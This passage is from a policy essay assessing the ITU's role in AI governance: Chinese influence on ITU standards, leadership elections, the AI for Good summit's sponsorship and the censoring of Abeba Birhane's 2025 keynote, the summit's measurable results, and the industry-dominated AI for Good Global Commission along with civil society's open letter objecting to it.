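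CAICT is also prominent in newer work. In March 2026 the ITU (2026) appointed Wang to chair a focus group on embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other physical machines. The vice-chairs come from a South Korean research institute and India's telecommunications department. The group's terms of reference include safety, privacy and human oversight, and anyone from an ITU member country can join without paying. Rights experts could take part before drafting begins, if they have the time. The group cannot approve standards, but its reports go to the study group that produced F.748.44.

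The focus group on identity for AI agents, which began in July 2026, has different leadership. Its chair is Debora Comparin of the French technology company Thales, according to the ITU, and its backers include Huawei, China Mobile, and the French and South Korean governments. In ITU's *LS update of SG17 on agentic AI* (2026), the parent study group sought close coordination with the Internet Engineering Task Force, but this will help only if the Internet's engineers take part.

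### From many proposals to authoritarian values

Critics infer that authoritarian values enter the standards because Chinese companies write many proposals. This inference holds only if the proposals pass, the approved texts contain those values, and governments act on them.

The evidence on the first point is mixed. The two most controversial proposals failed, while the street-light standard and F.748.44 passed. These cases are too few to give a success rate, and journalists chose the famous ones because they were alarming. They do suggest that the process can stop a draft once several governments object. It is much less likely to stop a harmful draft that looks routine, because drafts are approved if nobody objects.

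The content of the standards is harder to judge. ZTE's street light standard looks mostly like a bid for commercial advantage, and Western companies and governments have long used standards bodies for the same purpose. The facial recognition draft is much stronger evidence for the critics, because it recommended intrusive uses by police and omitted protections for the people scanned. It could do harm in a country with weak privacy law even if nobody meant it to export China's political system.

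The voluntary status of ITU standards is less reassuring in poorer countries, because governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy. However, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper of September 2019, Chinese companies were already supplying AI surveillance technology in 63 countries when China Telecom's standard was only a draft. Approval of the standard might have made further sales easier, but the companies evidently did not depend on it.

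Seizo Onoe, who directs the ITU's standards bureau, made the opposing case in *AI for Good 2026* (Onoe, 2026), arguing that open standards leave countries free to choose their suppliers. This is right when several suppliers can meet a standard on equal terms, but less convincing when a standard's text follows one company's product.

Western companies could reduce China's influence by taking a larger part in ITU standards work. Segal (2019), in *Cyber Week in Review*, explained that companies from outside Europe and North America tend to drive ITU standards because Western companies have other standards bodies to work in. Arnaud Taddei of Broadcom said of his Chinese counterparts that "they have planned it, they have organized themselves." More Western engineers would make bad drafts easier to spot, but they would not necessarily defend privacy, since some of their employers also sell surveillance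 products.

A human rights review would address the problem more directly. *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* argues that the ITU must respect human rights because it is part of the UN system, and suggests a consultative role for the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. A critic quoted in the same study thought the ITU was the wrong place to settle privacy questions. Both views can be right, because the ITU could send sensitive drafts to the High Commissioner's office without writing privacy policy itself. However, the American proposal to bar the ITU from ethics work would probably have made even that difficult.

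Bogdan-Martin's own argument supports such a review. In her 2026 keynote, she said that a standard builds a value into AI. She named transparency, trust and accountability as results, but did not mention human rights or say who should choose the values. She also describes the ITU as a neutral platform. Neutrality between states is a good reason for her staff to treat a proposal from CAICT like one from Broadcom, but it does not justify leaving either unexamined.

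### Do leadership posts matter?

Fiona Alexander, a former American official who worked on Internet governance, is more optimistic about China's influence. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026), she argued that the November elections left democracies in control of the ITU's leadership and that open battles with Russia and China over the Internet appeared to be fading. Bogdan-Martin and Onoe kept their posts, Eric Fournier of France will head the radio bureau, and Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated the Zimbabwean head of the development bureau.

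The deputy, Adel Darwish, comes from Bahrain, a monarchy rather than a democracy, so the claim holds for four of the five posts. China also won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board. Alexander wrote before the Doha conference ended, and CircleID later reported that the ITU's closing announcement left questions about its role in Internet governance unresolved.

The ITU's top officials have little effect on what study groups approve. Member states appoint the groups' chairs at a separate standards assembly, and the standards director announces each review but has no vote on the draft. New IP and the facial recognition draft both failed while Zhao Houlin, a Chinese national, was Secretary-General, and F.748.44 passed under an American Secretary-General and a Japanese standards director. A government worried about a particular draft would probably achieve more by having an engineer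 read it during the four-week review than by winning a top post at the Doha election.

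## Whether AI for Good is governance or a showcase

The ITU presents AI for Good as both a showcase and a contribution to AI governance. In *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026), it describes the annual summit as its flagship platform for "showcasing and helping scale up AI applications", particularly in developing countries. It also credited the governance talks at the 2024 and 2025 summits, in a circular, with advancing global cooperation on AI. Critics reply that the exhibition now dominates the summit and that the technology industry decides what is exhibited.

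The 2026 summit ran from 7 to 10 July at Palexpo, a convention centre in Geneva, with Switzerland as co-convener and over 50 UN partners. The exhibition floor had robots, brain-computer interfaces, autonomous vehicles and national pavilions. The programme also included start-up and youth robotics competitions, training workshops, a film festival, an art contest and the premiere of a documentary series executive-produced by Leonardo DiCaprio. Other sessions covered deepfakes, AI agent security, model testing and AI's energy use.

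The balance probably shifted towards the exhibition in 2026. The 2025 summit included a governance dialogue for ministers and officials, with co-chairs from France and the United Arab Emirates, according to the ITU (2025). In 2026 governments had the UN's Global Dialogue, a separate event held at Palexpo just before the summit's main stage opened.

Combined attendance at AI for Good and a parallel UN meeting on digital development was over 11,000 people from 169 countries in 2025. In 2026 it was over 12,000 from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The parallel meeting is the successor to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) of the early 2000s.

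The ITU ranks its sponsors in tiers but did not say in its announcement what each had paid. The "diamond" sponsors in 2026 were Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. The "gold" sponsors were a South Korean ministry and a Japanese one. Three of the top four were therefore governments or state-backed bodies, so the summit's main sponsors were not only technology companies. There were more companies in the lower tiers, where Google, Lenovo, HP and TikTok were "networking partners" and Cisco was a "session partner".

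The ITU also introduced a participation fee in 2026, which it said would improve attendees' experience. Member states, UN agencies, civil society organisations and people under 18 still got in free, and member companies and universities got a discount. The fee did not keep out organised critics, but a researcher with no such affiliation had to pay it.

### The Birhane keynote

The claim that sponsors shape what speakers may say rests mainly on one case. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave a keynote on 8 July 2025 that attacked the idea of AI for social good. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, wrote that she had submitted an abstract more than a month before the talk and her slides a week before. Two hours before the talk, organisers told her that she had to either remove the material they objected to or do a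 fireside chat without slides.

Birhane and the organisers went through her slides together. She took out references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She also dropped a slide that linked Meta to illegal downloading of data, she told Goudarzi (2025) in *AI for good, with caveats*. The last dispute was over a slide opposing the use of AI for war crimes, with the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. By her account, the organisers wanted her to delete it or add hundreds of other logos so that it would not incriminate those five companies. She refused, and they told her to withdraw, but changed their minds about ten minutes later. Birhane suspects that another speaker had worried them by suggesting that she talk to *The New York Times*.

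According to Coda Story, the ITU responded publicly that all speakers were "welcome to share their personal viewpoints" on technology's role in society, but it did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane said that nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her or apologised. She has published both the original and the censored slides.

Her account is credible, but it does not show that a sponsor asked for anything. An agency that answers to governments has its own reasons to avoid an argument about Gaza. The objection to the logos is harder to explain that way. If hundreds of extra logos would have made the slide acceptable, the organisers objected to it singling out particular companies. Three of the five, Microsoft, Google and Cisco, were on the list of sponsors and partners a year later. Staff may have wanted to protect such relationships without being told to, or they may have feared a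 defamation claim. In either case, they pressured an invited critic to stop naming companies.

The pressure only partly worked. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), Birhane still accused Microsoft and Google on stage of working with governments that enable war crimes, and she called on the UN to end its partnerships with such companies. She also said letting her speak was "a good start". The video of the talk is missing its first five or six minutes, and she says the organisers did not explain why.

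The late intervention looks more like panic than a settled vetting policy, though that is a guess. The ITU could remove much of the doubt by publishing its speaker rules and saying whether sponsors ever see slides in advance.

### Who decides what counts as good

Birhane counted 82 speakers on AI for Good's main stage in 2025, of whom 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. She argued that the companies selling AI should not define "good", because they gain when societies adopt it, while the public tends to bear the harm when a system goes wrong.

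Her figures leave another 37 speakers, presumably most of them from governments and international organisations. Industry was the largest group but not a majority. The low number of speakers from universities and civil society is better evidence for her argument, because they are the most likely to tell an audience that a product does not work.

Birhane gave an example of such a failure in her keynote. Amsterdam built an algorithm to assess people's eligibility for welfare. The city left out names, ages, nationalities and area codes, used only 15 criteria and invited outsiders to criticise the design. It still had to halt the project. Birhane concluded that existing AI systems cannot solve fundamentally social problems.

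One failed system cannot prove such a general claim, and people disagree more about who is eligible for welfare than about, say, which places flood warnings don't reach. But the example does point to a weakness in the summit's design, because participants at an event for finding uses of AI are unlikely to conclude that a city needs more caseworkers instead.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, took up the argument a week after the 2026 summit with an hour-long counter-event, *Not AI for Good*. Its organisers objected to the UN's partnerships with technology companies they link to human rights abuses and armed conflict. They argued that some of these companies have become defence contractors and are worsening the crises that humanitarian agencies are meant to relieve. The speakers included Birhane and Luxembourg's ambassador for cybersecurity. AI scholars and human rights advocates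 had made a similar case in an open letter the week before one of the summits, *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*.

Giulio Coppi of Access Now told Tech Policy Press that the Global Dialogue had warned of AI's humanitarian risks, while the summit spent the week listening to industry's idea of "good". This is somewhat unfair, because Bogdan-Martin's 2026 keynote at the summit covered AI's growing demand for electricity, job disruption, and agents that may soon build other agents with little human oversight. However, she did not connect any company with these problems, and the only technology giant she named was Google, as a partner in training students and teachers. The organisers had similarly been willing to let Birhane talk about harm if she left out company logos.

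### What the summit produces

The third claim is that AI for Good produces few results. The ITU's main evidence against this is a long list of activities. The table compares some figures from Bogdan-Martin's keynote and the ITU's March 2026 report to its Council with the kind of evidence that would show a result.

| Activity | What the ITU counts | What would show an effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Skills Coalition | 70 partners and over 200 courses in 13 languages | People who finished a course and used it in their work |
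| Young AI Leaders | Over 650 members in 50 countries | Projects that other people came to rely on |
| Database of AI standards | Over 800 standards and technical publications | Products or laws that follow them |
| Map of areas that mobile alerts cannot reach | Results for 33 countries | People who received a warning they would otherwise have missed |

Training is the easiest of these to check because the ITU set itself a target. In July 2025 it said the AI Skills Coalition aimed to train 10,000 people that year. The report to the Council nine months later gives no total for the coalition, though it gives some smaller figures, such as 253 participants from 16 countries at Japanese-funded workshops in Asia.

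The summit's own contribution to standards is also hard to isolate. The study groups work all year, and the summit is mostly an occasion to announce their standards or start something new, such as the 2026 focus groups on robots and AI agents. The 2025 summit launched the standards database and two papers on detecting deepfakes and verifying the origin of images and video. These could help a regulator who does not know which standards exist, but the ITU has not reported who uses the database or the papers.

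The Council paper highlights three policy reports from AI for Good, including one that the ITU prepared with the consultancy Deloitte. It cites "significant international media coverage" as a sign of the reports' influence, and praises AI for Good for "creating viral moments" that raise the ITU's visibility. Publicity can help a programme find partners, but it does not show that a government changed a policy.

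Some projects are closer to practical use. Regulators in Somalia and Madagascar are learning to use the map of alert coverage, and the ITU is helping to set up an AI service in Lesotho that advises small farmers. Bogdan-Martin's best example in the 2026 keynote was Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos who built a speech recognition system that works offline and adapted it to Kiswahili. His language model for health questionnaires won a competition the ITU ran with Zindi, a platform for data science contests. This is good evidence that AI for Good finds talented people working on neglected problems, but Bogdan-Martin did not say whether any clinic uses the system.

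The ITU could measure much more than it does, especially as it has asked its member states for more money for AI. Some benefits will probably never appear in any statistics, such as a minister picking up a good idea from another country's regulator at Palexpo. But even the ITU's 2025 review of its AI activities seems to have paid little attention to results. The criteria mentioned in the Council report are strategic priority, potential to grow, risk, funding and the resources required. The charge that the summit produces little is therefore unproven, but the ITU has not collected the evidence that would refute it.

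### The AI for Good Global Commission

The newest part of the programme is the AI for Good Global Commission, which held its first meeting at the 2026 summit. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair. According to the commission's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*, she holds that post permanently and the ITU acts as secretariat.

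Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026) lists 44 founding members, who fall into these groups:

- 27 from companies or investment firms, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Anthropic and ZTE
- eight from national governments
- six from intergovernmental bodies, including the ITU itself
- two from non-profit organisations
- one from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association

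Businesses hold more than 60% of the seats, and no member represents a university. The two members from non-profits are Jesper Brodin, who chairs a group of business leaders called The B Team and advises the IKEA Foundation, and Eric Salobir, a priest who heads the Human Technology Foundation. Neither represents a group that works mainly on human rights.

Developing countries did better, with African governments holding four of the eight government seats: Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, counts eight African seats in total, probably including Africans who lead organisations based elsewhere, such as Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of the World Trade Organization. The American and Chinese governments have no seat, although companies from both countries do.

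The AI for Good Global Commission cannot make rules. According to its *About the Commission*, it will meet once a year and issue calls to action, along with concrete initiatives, in three areas: access to AI, including infrastructure and skills; the use of AI on global problems; and trust, where members are to examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI development. According to his website, Paul Kagame said at the launch that the aim was to turn agreements into practical outcomes, not just to have a conversation.

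A membership dominated by companies suits some of these tasks better than others. Nvidia sells chips and Vodafone sells connections, so both have commercial reasons to help more countries get access to AI. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) likewise suggests that the Commission might have most success in bringing AI to people who lack internet access. But the companies' interests can conflict with the public's on questions of trust. The "appropriate level" of intervention is largely a question of how much governments should regulate companies like those on the Commission, and executives can hardly be neutral about that.

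The best-known objection came in an open letter to Bogdan-Martin from over 45 organisations and experts, which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) announced on 9 July in *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026). The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists, the Association for Progressive Communications, and Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics. ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* states that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". It asks for independent civil society and academic members, a regular way for outside experts to contribute, and an explanation of how the Commission relates to the Global Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel.

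The signatories welcomed the ITU's leadership on AI, including the AI for Good summit and the creation of the Commission, and thanked it for helping include civil society in the Global Dialogue. But they argued that the ITU had departed from its own tradition. The WSIS process, which the ITU has helped carry forward for more than two decades, made it a principle that governments and companies should not settle digital policy by themselves.

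This complaint differs from the usual one about the ITU, that governments have all the votes. Companies hold most of the Commission's seats and the great majority of ITU member states hold none, so the Commission's defenders cannot appeal to the equality of states. The signatories want seats alongside these companies, whereas Birhane wants the UN to end its partnerships with some of them.

The stronger argument for including civil society groups is that they can tell a commission how its projects affect people. Livingstone told Tech Policy Press that organisations working with vulnerable people hear soonest from those AI affects. Without them, a commission may not learn that a project has failed until long after announcing it as a success. Including them is harder to justify on democratic grounds, because a few extra seats would not give civil society control, and nobody elects the leaders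 of advocacy groups either.

The ITU's model for the new body is the Broadband Commission, which it set up with UNESCO in 2010 to promote internet access. Tech Policy Press treated this as a warning about voluntary initiatives, since a quarter of the world's population is still offline after 15 years of advocacy. But that figure doesn't show how much the Commission contributed. Most of today's internet users came online during those years, though cheaper smartphones and competition between mobile operators would have connected many of them anyway.

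The Broadband Commission is also a better guide to the new Commission's work on access to AI than to the rest of its work. Operators gained customers when more people got connected, so governments and industry wanted roughly the same thing. The same may be true of access to AI, but a developer can lose money by delaying a product for safety tests or by letting outsiders inspect it. The Broadband Commission's experience offers little reason to expect companies to do either voluntarily.

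### Bogdan-Martin's replies

Bogdan-Martin does not appear to have replied directly and publicly to the open letter or to Birhane. She may have answered privately, and the signatories asked to meet her in Geneva that week. The statement on Birhane's talk came from the ITU and did not address the specific cuts.

Bogdan-Martin's public statements have been more general. When the Commission was launched, she said that "no organization can single-handedly put AI at the service of all humanity" and that the work would need partners from across sectors. In her speech to the Global Dialogue, published by the ITU, she listed civil society among the groups that would discuss AI that week. This was true of the week as a whole, but the letter was about the Commission. Her promise of a seat at the table for everyone has the same limitation, because human rights groups have no seat on the Commission,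 for which the ITU provides the secretariat.

Bogdan-Martin did not mention the letter in her keynote on 8 July, a day before ECNL's announcement. Her theme was human agency, which she described as the power to decide "whether, when, and how AI acts on our behalf". She said everyone has this power, even without access to the most advanced models, and gave learning new skills and working on a standard as examples.

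This fits Adegoke, who had the skill to build a better system. It fits a welfare claimant in Amsterdam much less well, because the city decides whether to use an algorithm on her and training would not let her opt out. People like her need someone to speak for them where officials and companies discuss such systems. Bogdan-Martin's own definition of agency therefore supports the signatories' request, at least for a body that is supposed to examine how much intervention AI needs.

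The closest thing to an answer is a change to how the AI for Good Global Commission describes itself on its website. An earlier version said that it brought together leaders from government, business, civil society and international institutions. The later version omits civil society and adds that new commissioners will join, with a wider range of "stakeholder perspectives". The ITU has not explained either edit. Removing the mention of civil society made the description more accurate, and the line about new commissioners could mean that the ITU plans to do what the signatories asked. Appointing a few researchers and rights advocates who are free to criticise the other members would be a more convincing reply than more speeches about inclusion.
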